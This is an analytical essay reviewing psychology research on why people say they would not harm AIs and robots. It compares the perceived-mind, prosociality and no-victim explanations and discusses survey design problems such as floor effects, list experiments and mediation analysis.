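An AI with an experience score of 8 and an agency score of 30, fairly typical values for the AIs in the study, has a predicted moral patiency of about 27. If people saw no mind in it at all, the prediction would still be 17.

The 17-point gap implies that perceived feeling is not the only source of concern, but it overstates how much concern comes from other sources. Even the rock scored 12 on moral patiency, though people don't generally worry about rocks. Some respondents probably avoided the bottom of the scale or thought of the object's owner. A rating of 20 for wrongness also may not be equivalent to a rating of 20 for pain.

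Comparing two AIs avoids part of this problem, because a general reluctance to answer zero should raise both scores. Jennie scored 12 points higher than the Roomba on experience. According to the model, that should raise moral patiency by about 5 points, but the actual difference was 17.5. Jennie's agency score can't account for the rest, because it was the lowest of all the AIs.

Having a body may be part of the explanation. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the robot dog Spot and a self-driving Tesla, all of which have bodies that someone could damage. They are also expensive, but the researchers concluded from an additional analysis that concern for owners was unlikely to account for their findings.

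People's concern for things other than AIs also doesn't match how much they think those things can feel. They rated a river very low on experience but high on moral patiency. An earlier study found that people place AIs and robots further from the centre of their moral circle than murderers or even apple trees, which have no obvious mind.

Perceived feeling still matters. In the model, a one-point increase in perceived experience predicted more than twice as large an increase in moral patiency as a one-point increase in perceived agency. The link between experience and moral patiency was also somewhat stronger for AIs than for the other entities. When people do see feeling in a machine, they appear to care about it. But they see so little, and the amount varies so little from one AI to the next, that it can't explain much of the concern they report. Familiarity with AI was also associated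 with slightly more concern, even among people who saw the same amount of mind.

### Asking about AIs without calling them sentient

The main AIMS survey asks how people should treat *sentient* AIs. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a one-off supplement in which 1,099 US adults answered several of the same questions with that word removed, in the summer of 2023. For example, the respect item became "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect."

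A majority still agreed that AIs should be treated with respect when the statement left out the word "sentient". If people wanted respect only for AIs that can feel, most of this agreement should have disappeared, because only about a fifth of Americans believed at the time that any existing AI was sentient. Respondents also tended to agree that torturing AIs is wrong, but there was less support for giving all AIs legal rights or welfare standards.

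However, the two surveys also differ in framing. The main survey presented AI as a moral topic, while the supplement focused on risk and safety and asked about human extinction before asking about treating AIs well. People who saw AI as more dangerous also tended to care less about how it is treated, so a drop in support between the two surveys could come from fear as easily as from the missing word. But both the missing word and the focus on risk should have lowered concern, which makes it more telling that a majority still favoured respect.

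Even so, these respondents may have been thinking of AIs that can feel. The supplement defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities that "may exist now or in the future", including virtual copies of human brains. Someone who pictures a copy of a human brain can easily imagine it suffering without seeing the word "sentient". The word "torturing" may also suggest suffering by itself, since it is hard to imagine torturing something that feels nothing.

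Three further questions were about what people should do if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, developed the capacity to suffer. Most respondents agreed that we should then avoid causing it unnecessary suffering and pay more attention to its welfare, and about half agreed that we should respect its personhood. Respondents who saw more mind in current language models also tended to be more concerned about how people treat AIs. Many people thus seem to accept the principle behind the perceived-mind account, that an AI would deserve protection if it could suffer. But if they believe that today's chatbots can't suffer, the principle gives them no reason not to insult one.

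## Low intent because no victim is seen

The no-victim account starts from the idea that people who believe chatbots can't suffer may also see no point in attacking them. Harming ordinarily means leaving someone worse off, and these people don't see a chatbot as someone. A sadist with this belief would get nothing out of an attack. A vengeful person would have no culprit to punish, because a program without a mind can give a wrong answer but can't mean any harm. Without a victim, the attack is only typing some words or closing a window, which few people would call harm.

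This would explain why people who rate ChatGPT the same as a rock on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain can still say they wouldn't hurt an AI, since they have little urge to hurt one.

The argument is weakest on revenge. Resentment depends on thinking that someone acted on purpose, which requires agency rather than experience, and people attribute much more agency than experience to machines, so a user can be sure that a chatbot feels nothing and still feel that it lied to them.

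### Three meanings of a low answer

Suppose a survey asks people how likely they are, in the next month, to read their partner's private messages, repaint a neighbour's fence at night, and embarrass the number seven. Most would answer "very unlikely" to all three, but for different reasons. Some are tempted to read the messages but would hold back. They have no reason to repaint the fence, so leaving it alone takes no willpower. A number can't be embarrassed, so a sensible respondent would skip that question if the form allowed it.

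People who report little intention to harm an AI may mean "I would refrain", "I have no reason to" or "the question does not apply". The prosociality and perceived-mind accounts are attempts to explain why people would refrain. According to the no-victim account, most respondents mean one of the other two things.

The difference matters for predicting behaviour. People who have no reason to harm an AI may change their minds as soon as they have a reason, while those who think the question doesn't apply haven't predicted what they would do.

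Researchers can easily overlook people who reject the question. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 US adults to write short stories about humans treating a robot well or badly, and excluded responses that totally rejected a prompt's premise. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of what people can imagine, but a test of the no-victim account would need to count them.

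### When mistreatment has a point

If people report low intent only because they see no point in harming an AI, they should readily mistreat one when doing so is useful, amusing or a relief, because nothing holds them back. The insults that follow a chatbot's mistakes fit this prediction, since swearing relieves frustration.

Abuse for amusement is harder to explain by a failure to see a victim. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes a paradox about bullying. Bullies want to intimidate or humiliate, so they need a target they think can feel intimidated or humiliated. Seeing a mind in a robot should make people keener to protect it, but it should also make the robot worth bullying.

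Some robot abuse does look like bullying. Keijsers and colleagues mention interviews with children who physically and verbally abused a humanoid robot called Robovie in a shopping mall. Most of the children saw it as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. The no-victim account doesn't easily explain their behavior, because they apparently saw something like a victim and attacked it anyway.

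Other evidence fits the account better. Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, found that the less mind participants attributed to a virtual robot, the more aggressively they responded to it. Evidently, not believing that a robot has a mind doesn't stop people from being rude to it when they have the opportunity.

However, the perceived-mind account predicts the same result, and the study can't show that low perceived mind caused the aggression. The researchers tried to lower perceived mind by making some participants feel powerful, which leads people to see less mind in other humans. This didn't work with robots, and participants who felt powerful were significantly less abusive towards the less human-like robot. That leaves only a correlation, and the aggression could have lowered perceived mind instead, because people who have just been rude to a robot have a motive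 to decide that it has no mind.

*Mindless Robots get Bullied* found that how human-like the robot was did not predict aggression, but it may matter in ordinary conversations. In 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, users made more aggressive and sexual comments when it behaved in a more human-like way. Cleverbot's behaviour was not varied experimentally, so the cause is uncertain, but the pattern does not fit easily with the no-victim account.

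Perceived mind can also make people harsher when they feel threatened. In one task, participants could punish Nao, a small humanoid robot, for wrong answers by cutting its energy supply. Among those who had to follow instructions about which answers were right, people who saw more mind in the robot generally punished it less. After a video that mentioned the dangers of robots, people who saw more mind in it punished it more.

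Some of the confusion may come from treating human-likeness as a single quality. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster studied how 160 people responded to online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba. The results suggest that people see more of a mind in robots with unexpectedly human-like abilities, whereas a robot's appearance may do more to make people feel compassionate and protective. A chatbot that talks like a person but has no face could therefore seem to have a mind without making people feel protective.

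### A robot's mind and a humiliating review

Keijsers and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether describing a robot as having a mind would restrain people from mistreating it. In the first, 193 people read that a robot either had moods and its own personality or only appeared to, and then read about someone mistreating it. Those who read about the robot with a mind condemned the mistreatment slightly more (an average of 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96).

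In the second experiment, 67 people on a university campus spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that chirps and makes facial expressions with its eyes. They tried a list of commands and actions, including telling Vector it was a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Again, participants condemned mistreatment more if they had read that Vector could think and feel (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.57).

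Each participant also chose one of four reviews for the researchers to display next to Vector at an open day. Two were condescending, including one that said Vector "knows he's just a silly little robot". Describing Vector as having a mind had no significant effect on whether people chose a condescending review. Surprisingly, people who condemned mistreatment more were also more likely to choose one, with each extra point on the condemnation scale roughly tripling the odds.

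The researchers concluded that making a robot seem to have a mind may not discourage bullying. But their measure of humiliation is too mild to support much of a conclusion. All four reviews were positive, and one of the two "condescending" ones called Vector "an adorable robot companion". People in a pilot study hardly found that review condescending, rating it 3.15 on a scale from 1 (very condescending) to 5 (not condescending at all). Participants who chose it may simply have liked Vector, which would also explain why they objected to people mistreating it.

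### Seeing a victim because of the harm

According to the no-victim account, people see no mind in an AI and conclude that nobody can harm it. But people also reason in the opposite direction, and tend to imagine a victim when an act looks like harm.

Ward, Olsen and Wegner demonstrated this "harm-made mind" effect in 2013 with stories about beings that people usually think have little or no mind. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes a story in which a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Other victims were a corpse and George, the social robot stabbed with a scalpel. In each case, participants attributed more mind to the victim when somebody intentionally did the harm.

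Psychologists call the proposed explanation dyadic completion. People expect a moral wrong to involve both an agent and a patient, the one who is harmed, so when they see a malicious agent, they imagine that the target can feel. Wieringa and colleagues report that unintentional harm did not have the same effect. When the victim was an ordinary conscious human, participants in the 2013 study instead attributed less mind to the person after the harm, perhaps because they were dehumanising the victim.

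The effect complicates the idea that people find a question about harming AI meaningless. A question about "tormenting" a chatbot describes intentional harm, and reading it could be enough to make respondents wonder whether the chatbot can suffer. This matters less if the effect is small, and later experiments have found smaller effects than the original.

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the story about George and added a version in which he had no emotional abilities. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead. Each of their 253 participants saw one image of a human or robotic avatar, with or without a burn on its face. In the image, a hand held out a taser or a flower. The table shows how far participants agreed that the robots could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

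| Robot | Unharmed | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| George without emotional abilities, Experiment 1 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| George without emotional abilities, Experiment 2 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| George with emotional abilities, Experiment 1 | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| George with emotional abilities, Experiment 2 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Robotic avatar facing a flower | 1.93 | 2.45 |
| Robotic avatar facing a taser | 2.19 | 2.77 |

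Harm raised the rating in every row, but never to the midpoint of 4. In the experiments with George, the stabbing accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in pain ratings. It mostly made people disagree less strongly with the idea that he could feel pain. Wieringa and colleagues had expected a bigger effect when George could show emotions, but found no significant evidence of one.

The avatar study also raises doubts about the explanation. If a malicious agent leads people to imagine a victim, the taser should have increased perceived mind more than the flower did, but the difference was not significant. Küster and Swiderska note that dyadic completion could still be occurring, because a kind act also needs a recipient. A simpler possibility is that a burn makes people think of skin, and therefore of a body that can feel pain.

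Participants also rated the gesture from 1 (definitely morally wrong) to 7 (definitely morally right). Pointing the taser at the human avatar scored 2.29, while pointing it at the robot scored 3.63, not far from neutral. Participants recognised the hostile intention towards the robot but saw much less wrong with it, as the no-victim account would predict.

People who read about George were less indifferent. Those who read that Dr Richardson stabbed George condemned the act, and they thought him a much less prosocial person than did those who read that he oiled George's circuits. They mostly doubted that George could feel pain, so their disapproval limits how much the no-victim account can explain, because people who disapprove of an act have some reason to avoid it even if they see no victim.

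A robot's response to abuse also affects how much mistreatment people see. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), participants watched an actor abuse a small robot during a game. They perceived more verbal mistreatment, and felt more distressed, when the robot briefly shut down afterwards than when it reacted emotionally or did nothing. A chatbot that ends an abusive conversation might have a similar effect on its user.

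### Humanised and dehumanised at once

Wieringa and colleagues concluded that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it. They split the effect of the stabbing on George's overall perceived mind into a part that works through perceived pain and a remainder:

total effect = effect through pain + remaining effect

- Experiment 1: −0.05 = 0.13 − 0.18
- Experiment 2: −0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21

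The positive part arises because the stabbing made people think George was more capable of pain, and those who thought so also attributed more mind to him in general. The negative part is that, among people who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in him. The two parts almost cancel out, so the stabbing did not measurably change perceived mind overall, whereas the 2013 study had found an increase.

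The researchers suggest that people may deny the robot a mind to justify the harm. Alternatively, people may react automatically to the harm and then remind themselves that George is a machine. If so, survey respondents who answer quickly might see more of a victim in a chatbot than those who stop to think.

But the negative part could appear even if nobody denied George a mind. Suppose two people both rate his capacity for pain at 3. One read about the stabbing, which may have raised their rating. The other read about the oiling and gave a 3 without that influence, so they probably see more mind in robots generally. Comparing the two would make it look as if the stabbing had dehumanised George. The safer conclusion is that harm slightly increased perceived pain but had little effect on perceived mind as a whole.

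Seeing no victim is also different from seeing a victim who doesn't matter. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, Agnieszka Wykowska, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Italian Institute of Technology, says she thinks people readily ostracise robots because robots belong to an out-group. People who treat a robot as an outsider still treat it as someone, whereas on the no-victim account they don't see anyone to exclude.

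### Helping a robot instead

Helping a robot can lead people to perceive a mind in it, as harming one can. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, 129 people in Japan, most of them young, imagined that a relative's housework robot had broken down. In the scenario, either they or the relative then repaired the robot or just moved it to the next room.

Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated it as more capable of feeling pleasure than did those who imagined moving it. They were also more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked, and the pleasure ratings statistically accounted for this difference. Imagining that a relative repaired it had no such effect. A person who regularly helps a machine might therefore come to see it as a potential victim, even if a bystander does not.

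Participants may have been reluctant to throw the robot away for another reason. People who have repaired something may not want to waste the effort, whether or not they think it can feel. Imagining the repair also did not make participants more reluctant to hit the robot with a bat. If they had come to see it as a victim, one would expect their reluctance to hit it to increase at least as much as their reluctance to throw it away, unless most were already very reluctant to hit it.

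Whether people see a victim also depends partly on their personality. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness towards others, thought the robot was less capable of pleasure and less deserving of moral rights. Psychopathy was measured before the story, so the story can't have influenced the scores. This link makes the prosociality and no-victim accounts harder to separate, since a callous person may report no qualms about harming a robot because they don't see it as a victim.

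### What people count as harming a machine

Respondents who do see a possible victim may still disagree about what would harm it. The stories Banks collected give some idea of which harms come to mind. Participants watched a video of a robot called Ray, which looked like a human, a spider or a one-eyed machine. Those given the harm prompt then had to describe someone treating Ray "with harshness and disregard for its physical, mental or emotional well-being".

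Participants' stories mentioned physical attacks most often (131 times), such as kicking Ray, smashing it or throwing it in a fire. Verbal attacks, such as threats or calling Ray a "can opener" or "microwave", came up 54 times. In another 51 mentions, people treated Ray as an object, for instance by selling its parts for scrap. Banks notes that the characters who did this weren't necessarily trying to cause harm, because they did not think Ray could experience it. These participants had in effect invented people who saw no victim and mistreated the robot for money or convenience.

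Participants gave stranger examples of harm in response to other prompts. They thought it would be unfair to violate Ray's warranty. They said someone could degrade Ray by hacking it, covering it in graffiti or teaching it to swear, and oppress it by locking it in a room or forcing it to work until its parts failed.

The stories show that people can easily imagine a robot as a victim, but not that they believe it is one. The prompts asked about Ray's well-being, and people can write about a robot's suffering without believing it is real. Ray also had a body and had introduced itself. More than half of the mentions in the three main harm themes were physical attacks, which nobody can carry out on a chatbot by typing.

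With software, "harm" could mean several things, and people who see no mind in it may answer "very unlikely" for a different reason each time:

- An insult needs no victim if the aim is to let off steam, so respondents may not think of it as harm at all.
- Deleting a chatbot might seem like killing it to someone who sees a mind there, but like tidying up to someone who doesn't.
- Damage to property has a victim even if the AI feels nothing, because the owner loses money. People may rule it out because it is illegal or because they wouldn't know how to do it.
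- Torment needs a target that can suffer, so this is where a person who sees no mind is most likely to find the question meaningless.

In each story in the first experiment by Keijsers and colleagues, someone mistreated a robot in one of four ways: by tampering with its energy supply, verbally abusing it, refusing to share a reward with it, or switching it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode. How strongly participants condemned the mistreatment did not differ significantly between the four. Only about 50 people read each story, so the study could have missed modest differences.

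People can also see a victim in one act but not in another. Keijsers and colleagues describe a study in which children thought it was wrong to crush a social robot, or to shut it away after it said this distressed it, but most saw nothing wrong with owning and selling it. If adults make similar distinctions, a single question about "harming an AI" will combine answers about different acts. A respondent who pictures someone smashing a robot may truthfully answer "very unlikely", then delete a chatbot's memory of their conversations without connecting the two.

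## How studies can tell the explanations apart

Researchers can't tell from a single answer of "very unlikely" why the respondent gave it. They learn more by changing something about the situation and checking whether the answer changes, because the explanations differ on which changes should matter.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how five conditions should affect a person's intent to harm an AI. Act aversion has its own row because it could keep people's intent low regardless of their character or beliefs about AI. In the last column, the person neither makes a violent movement nor sees the result, as when one click on a website damages a robot in another city.

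| Explanation | The AI seems to have more mind | The person is less prosocial | Harm pays | The target is a plain object or an animal | The harm is out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | Little change | Higher | Rises, mainly among less kind people | Low for an animal; low for an object only if it seems like an "other" | Little change |
| Perceived mind | Falls | Little change among people who see the same amount of mind | Rises, most among people who see little mind | Higher for an object, lower for an animal | Little change |
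| No victim | Stays low, or rises among people who enjoy cruelty | Little change | Rises sharply | Equally low for an object; for an animal, depends on the person | Little change |
| Act aversion | Little change | Somewhat higher | Rises less if the act looks violent | Depends on how the act looks | Rises |

The explanations are treated separately here, but most people's reasons are probably mixed. Some cells are also less certain than they look. For example, under the perceived-mind account, hiding the harm should make little difference because the AI would suffer just as much, but people who don't see a robot flinch may also see less mind in it.

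The perceived-mind and no-victim accounts are the hardest pair to separate. Both predict that people who see no mind in a chatbot will readily harm it when they gain something by doing so. When there is nothing to gain, the perceived-mind account predicts that these people will report more intent to harm than everyone else, while the no-victim account predicts that they will report almost none. If hardly anyone reports any intent to harm without gain, this difference will be too small to detect.

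Researchers could easily learn more by adding a question about a plain object. For example, they could ask the same people how willing they would be to throw away a working housework robot and a working toaster. If people are equally reluctant in both cases, their reluctance about the robot doesn't need an explanation that involves minds, because they may just dislike waste. The comparison works only for acts that make sense for both targets, which rules out torment.

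### A model with four numbers

The simplest statistical model that includes both kindness and perceived mind is:

intent = a + b × kindness + c × mind + d × (kindness × mind) + error

"Kindness" is a person's score on a scale of general prosociality, and "mind" is how much experience they attribute to the AI. The error term covers everything else that makes people differ. The four coefficients mean:

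- *a* is the expected intent of someone who scores zero on kindness and sees no mind in the AI.
- *b* is how much intent changes with each extra point of kindness, among people who see no mind.
- *c* is how much intent changes with each extra point of perceived mind, among people who score zero on kindness.
- *d* is how much stronger or weaker the effect of kindness becomes with each extra point of perceived mind. It also works the other way round, as the change in the effect of perceived mind with each extra point of kindness.

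If the prosociality account is right, *b* should be clearly negative and *c* and *d* should be small. If the perceived-mind account is right, *c* should be negative. If kind people spare an AI only when they see a mind in it, most of the effect should appear in *d*. The no-victim account mainly concerns *a*, which should be low when harm is pointless and high when harm benefits the person doing it.

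Here is an invented example. Researchers ask people how likely they are, from 0 to 100, to make a chatbot beg for mercy in exchange for $5. Kindness and perceived mind each run from 0 to 10, and the researchers find that *a* = 60, *b* = −3, *c* = −1 and *d* = −0.3. The model then predicts these answers:

| | Sees no mind (0) | Sees some mind (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly unkind person (2) | 54 | 46 |
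| Kind person (8) | 36 | 19 |

For the kind person who sees some mind, the calculation is 60 − 3 × 8 − 1 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 × 5 = 19. Seeing some mind lowers the unkind person's answer by 8 points and the kind person's by 17. Kindness lowers the answer even when people see no mind, but it does so more when they see some. The hammer experiment with Frank, the bug-shaped robot, found a similar pattern.

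Now suppose the researchers offer no money, and *a* drops from 60 to 5. The formula gives −1 for the unkind person who sees no mind and lower numbers for the other three. Nobody can answer below 0, so all four answer 0. Kindness and perceived mind still have the same effects in the formula, but the survey can no longer detect them.

### When nearly everyone answers 1

The same thing happens on an ordinary seven-point scale. Suppose 95 people in 100 answer 1 ("very unlikely") and the other five answer 3. The average is (95 × 1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = 1.10. If reading a story about the AI's feelings then leads all five to answer 1, the average drops by only a tenth of a point, to 1.00, even though the story has eliminated all reported intent.

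A floor hides decreases far more than increases. Suppose people's underlying intent follows a bell curve, and only the top 5% have enough of it to answer above 1. The next table shows the effect of a strong cause that moves everyone's underlying intent by one standard deviation, assuming for simplicity that everyone who answers above 1 answers 3.

| Change in underlying intent | Share who answer above 1 | Average answer |
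|---|---|---|
| Down one standard deviation | 0.4% | 1.01 |
| No change | 5% | 1.10 |
| Up one standard deviation | 26% | 1.52 |

The upward shift changes the average by 0.42, while the equally large downward shift changes it by only 0.09. The effect of trying to make people kinder to AI, for example by describing its feelings, is therefore harder to detect. Effects would be easier to detect in studies that start with conditions that weaken restraint, such as a reward for harm, and then test what restores it.

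A floor can also create a false interaction. If kind people already answer 1, the lowest option, a story about the AI's feelings can't lower their answers, but it can lower those of less kind people from 3 to 2. Researchers might then conclude that perceived mind restrains only less kind people, even though the scale couldn't have shown a drop among kind people.

Ratings of perceived mind also show a floor effect, because most people rate robots' capacity to feel pain very low. Wieringa and colleagues applied a logarithmic transformation to make these ratings fit their statistical test better, and it didn't change which results were significant. The transformation changes the spacing between ratings, but everyone who answered 1 still has the same score.

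*We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* describes a case where such a floor may have hidden a real link. An earlier survey found that people high in psychopathy attribute less experience to humans and animals, but it found no such link for robots. Tanibe and colleagues suspected this was because almost everyone attributes very little experience to robots. In their own study, which included a story about helping a robot, the link did appear.

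One simple remedy is to ask about milder acts, such as insulting a chatbot for fun, which more people will admit they might do. Researchers can report both the average and the share of people who answer above 1. They can also add a box for "this question makes no sense to me", which would help test the no-victim account directly.

### Putting a price on harm

Forced trade-offs move people away from the bottom of the scale by making every option involve a sacrifice. In the paired comparisons by Ladak and colleagues, for example, participants could not give both AIs the same answer, although such choices only rank the targets.

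Offering people money to harm an AI would give a more absolute measure than a rating scale. Two people might both say they are "very unlikely" to torment a chatbot, even though one would do it for $2 and the other only for $200. If researchers also asked how much people would want for damaging a plain object, they could estimate how much of the price is specific to the AI.

However, someone who would torment a chatbot for $200 may have no intention of doing so unpaid. The amount people ask for measures how strong their restraint is, not how likely they are to cause harm in daily life. They might also ask for a lot of money because the offer seems suspicious.

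Researchers can also observe actual choices. In the AI Harm Game, the laboratory game from *Moral Concern for AI*, participants chose harm about half the time, so the rate can rise or fall.

### Hiding individual answers in a list

Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether people answer 1 because they are ashamed of the truth. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and show both the same list of statements, except that one group's list has an extra, sensitive statement. Respondents say how many of the statements apply to them, but not which ones. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

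*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey about vote buying in Kenya's 2007 elections. One group saw an ordinary list of four statements, such as "You met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy." A second group saw the same list plus a statement about voting for somebody because they had given the respondent money. The average count was 1.73 in the first group and 1.96 in the second, which suggests that money had influenced about 23% of voters, clearly more than the share who admitted it when asked directly.

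A list about AI could combine harmless statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe", with "I have tried to make a chatbot suffer." If a respondent reported only that two of the statements were true, nobody could tell whether the attempt at cruelty was one of them.

This privacy requires a much larger sample because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and the other statements add noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that, under typical conditions, a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one, roughly halves the variance, but the method still needs many more people than a direct question.

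A list experiment with 2,000 people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If 5% of people intended to torment a chatbot, the confidence interval would typically run from about −3% to 13%, so the study couldn't rule out that nobody did. For the same study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, kind and unkind people, the gap would have to be more than 20 percentage points. List experiments are therefore poorly suited to telling the explanations apart, which requires comparing such groups.

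List experiments may not be very necessary either. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias in direct answers is typically below 10 percentage points, with almost none in measures of prejudice. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019) combined 246 comparisons from 54 studies and found that lists gave estimates for sensitive items about 9 percentage points higher than direct questions did. Another meta-analysis, *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, concluded that the method generally works but needs to become more reliable.

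Blair and colleagues argue that sensitive questions distort answers only when respondents have some person or organisation in mind, think it could learn their answer, think it prefers a certain answer, and expect negative consequences for giving a different one. An anonymous online survey about chatbots may not meet all four conditions, because few people will worry about what a stranger thinks of how they treat software.

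Someone who doesn't want to think of themselves as cruel may deny an intention to harm even when nobody else could find out. A list experiment doesn't prevent this, because respondents still know which statements they are counting. If concern for one's own character is part of why people report low intent, list experiments won't detect it.

### Correlations between kindness, mind and restraint

Even with better measures, correlations can be misleading. Kind people may attribute more mind to AI, which would make perceived mind seem to reduce the intention to harm AI even if it had no effect.

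Suppose, in another invented example, that intent to harm a chatbot depends only on kindness. People who score 2 on kindness rate the chatbot's mind at 1 and report an intent of 52. Those who score 8 rate its mind at 4 and report an intent of 28. A researcher who doesn't measure kindness will find that intent drops by 8 points for every extra point of mind, but persuading people that the chatbot has a mind wouldn't change their intent.

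The researcher could measure kindness too and compare people who are equally kind. This helps only as far as the kindness scale is accurate. A short, noisy questionnaire leaves some differences in kindness unmeasured, and the researcher will mistake their effects for effects of perceived mind.

Restraint can also affect perceived mind, since both helping and harming a robot can change how much mind people see in it. Someone who often thanks their chatbot and has never insulted it might gradually come to think it has feelings.

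Researchers often try to settle the order of events with mediation analysis. This splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step, the mediator, and a remainder. In a study of harm to AI, the effect through perceived mind would be:

(effect of the story on perceived mind) × (link between perceived mind and intent)

Because readers are randomly assigned to stories, average differences in their answers can be attributed to which story they read. How much mind each reader perceives is not randomly assigned, so its link to their answers is still a correlation.

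Suppose a story about a chatbot's feelings raises perceived mind by 1 point but has no effect on intent to harm it. Among both people who read the story and people who don't, kind people rate the chatbot's mind 2 points higher than unkind people do and report 10 points less intent, so intent appears to fall by 5 points for each point of perceived mind. Multiplying 1 by −5 gives an estimated 5-point reduction in intent through perceived mind. Because the total effect is zero, the analysis must also produce an estimated 5-point increase through some other route, though neither effect exists. Part of the opposing effects that Wieringa and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

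Measuring the steps in the right order doesn't solve this. Tanibe and colleagues asked about the robot's mind before asking how reluctant people were to throw it away, but people who had just said the robot could feel pleasure may have wanted to give consistent answers. Wieringa and colleagues' mediator, the capacity for pain, was also so similar to their outcome, perceived mind in general, that the outcome could easily have influenced the mediator instead.

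### What random assignment fixes

Suppose researchers randomly choose which participants read that a chatbot has feelings. With enough participants, both groups will contain similar numbers of kind people, science fiction fans and people recently frustrated by a chatbot. If the groups then differ in their intent to harm the chatbot by more than chance would explain, reading that it has feelings must have caused the difference.

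But the researchers still don't know which part of the story mattered. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an imaginary assistant as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and that this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. If their sentience description reduces people's willingness to harm the assistant, this could be because the assistant seems able to feel, because it seems to have goals of its own, or both. A description may also make an AI seem more expensive or likeable, and participants may guess from it which answer the researchers want.

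Researchers can reduce this problem by varying several qualities separately and checking how each description changes every relevant belief. They can also use otherwise dissimilar stories that all suggest feeling. If a story about a chatbot that dreads deletion and one about a robot that enjoys music reduce intent to harm by similar amounts, the fact that both suggest feeling becomes a better explanation.

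Researchers can't randomly assign people to be kind. They can put people in a generous mood for a few minutes, but not give them a lasting disposition. The next best option is to measure kindness in advance, preferably on another day so that the questions don't remind people to be nice, and then assign the stories at random. This gives a sound estimate of whether the story affects kind people more than unkind ones. It doesn't prove that kindness itself causes any difference, since kind people may also differ from others in age, religion or how much they use AI.

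A more informative experiment would measure participants' kindness, then randomly vary whether the AI seems to have feelings and whether participants gain from harming it, with a plain object for comparison. It would need a large sample, because detecting that the effect of apparent feelings depends on whether participants gain from harm takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

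### Two regressions on attitudes to AI

Existing surveys are much further from this ideal, but two of them measure both general dispositions and beliefs about AI minds. Both use regression, which estimates how closely each predictor is linked to an outcome when the other predictors stay the same. A standardised coefficient of 0.20 means people who are one standard deviation higher on the predictor are, on average, 0.20 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

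Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans online for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* and analysed 283 of the responses. They added predictors in stages, starting with demographics and ending with emotions towards AI. The outcome closest to harm was moral exclusion, the belief that considerations of fairness don't apply to AIs. The full model explained 70% of the variation in moral exclusion, which is unusually high for an attitude survey.

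In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed 2,401 responses from the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs are widespread and rated, among other things, how cruelly people would treat them. Their model explained 22% of the variation in expected cruelty.

| Predictor | Moral exclusion of AIs | Expected cruelty to sentient AIs |
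|---|---|---|
| Substratism (prejudice against AIs for not being biological) | 0.48 | Not included |
| Techno-animism (belief that technology can have a spirit) | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | −0.36 | Not included |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −0.29 | Not included |
| Global citizenship | −0.16 (not significant after correction) | Not included |
| Tendency to see human qualities in non-human things | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.18 |
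| Preference for social hierarchy | 0.02 (not significant) | Not included |
| Mind perceived in current AIs | Not included | 0.14 |

The correction reduces the risk that some of the many predictors look important by chance.

In the 2022 study, the strongest predictors concerned technology and AI rather than general kindness. The measure in the table closest to a prosocial disposition is global citizenship, which includes a sense of responsibility for global issues. It was only weakly linked to moral exclusion. It did predict a wider moral circle (0.23), but that measure mostly covered humans, animals and plants. A preference for hierarchy did not predict excluding AIs, although one might expect it to. Most participants scored near the bottom of that scale (an average of 2.26 out of 7), so there was little variation in hierarchy scores to predict exclusion.

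This is only weak evidence against the prosociality account. The study didn't measure empathy, honesty or willingness to help a stranger. Substratism, the strongest predictor, also had an advantage, because one of the statements used to measure it was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Agreeing with that is close to saying that AIs don't deserve fairness, so the strong link doesn't explain much.

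Pauketat and Anthis treated perceived mind as an outcome in their regressions, which therefore can't show whether it predicts moral exclusion after controlling for other beliefs. The simple correlations fit the perceived-mind account. People who saw more mind in current AIs morally excluded AIs less (−0.41), and the correlation was stronger for the mind they expected future AIs to have (−0.58).

Participants could also donate part of a $2 bonus to charities working on animal welfare or risks of future suffering. How much they gave was unrelated to how much mind they perceived in current AIs (−0.03). But most of the money went to animal and wildlife charities, so the donations are a poor measure of concern for AI.

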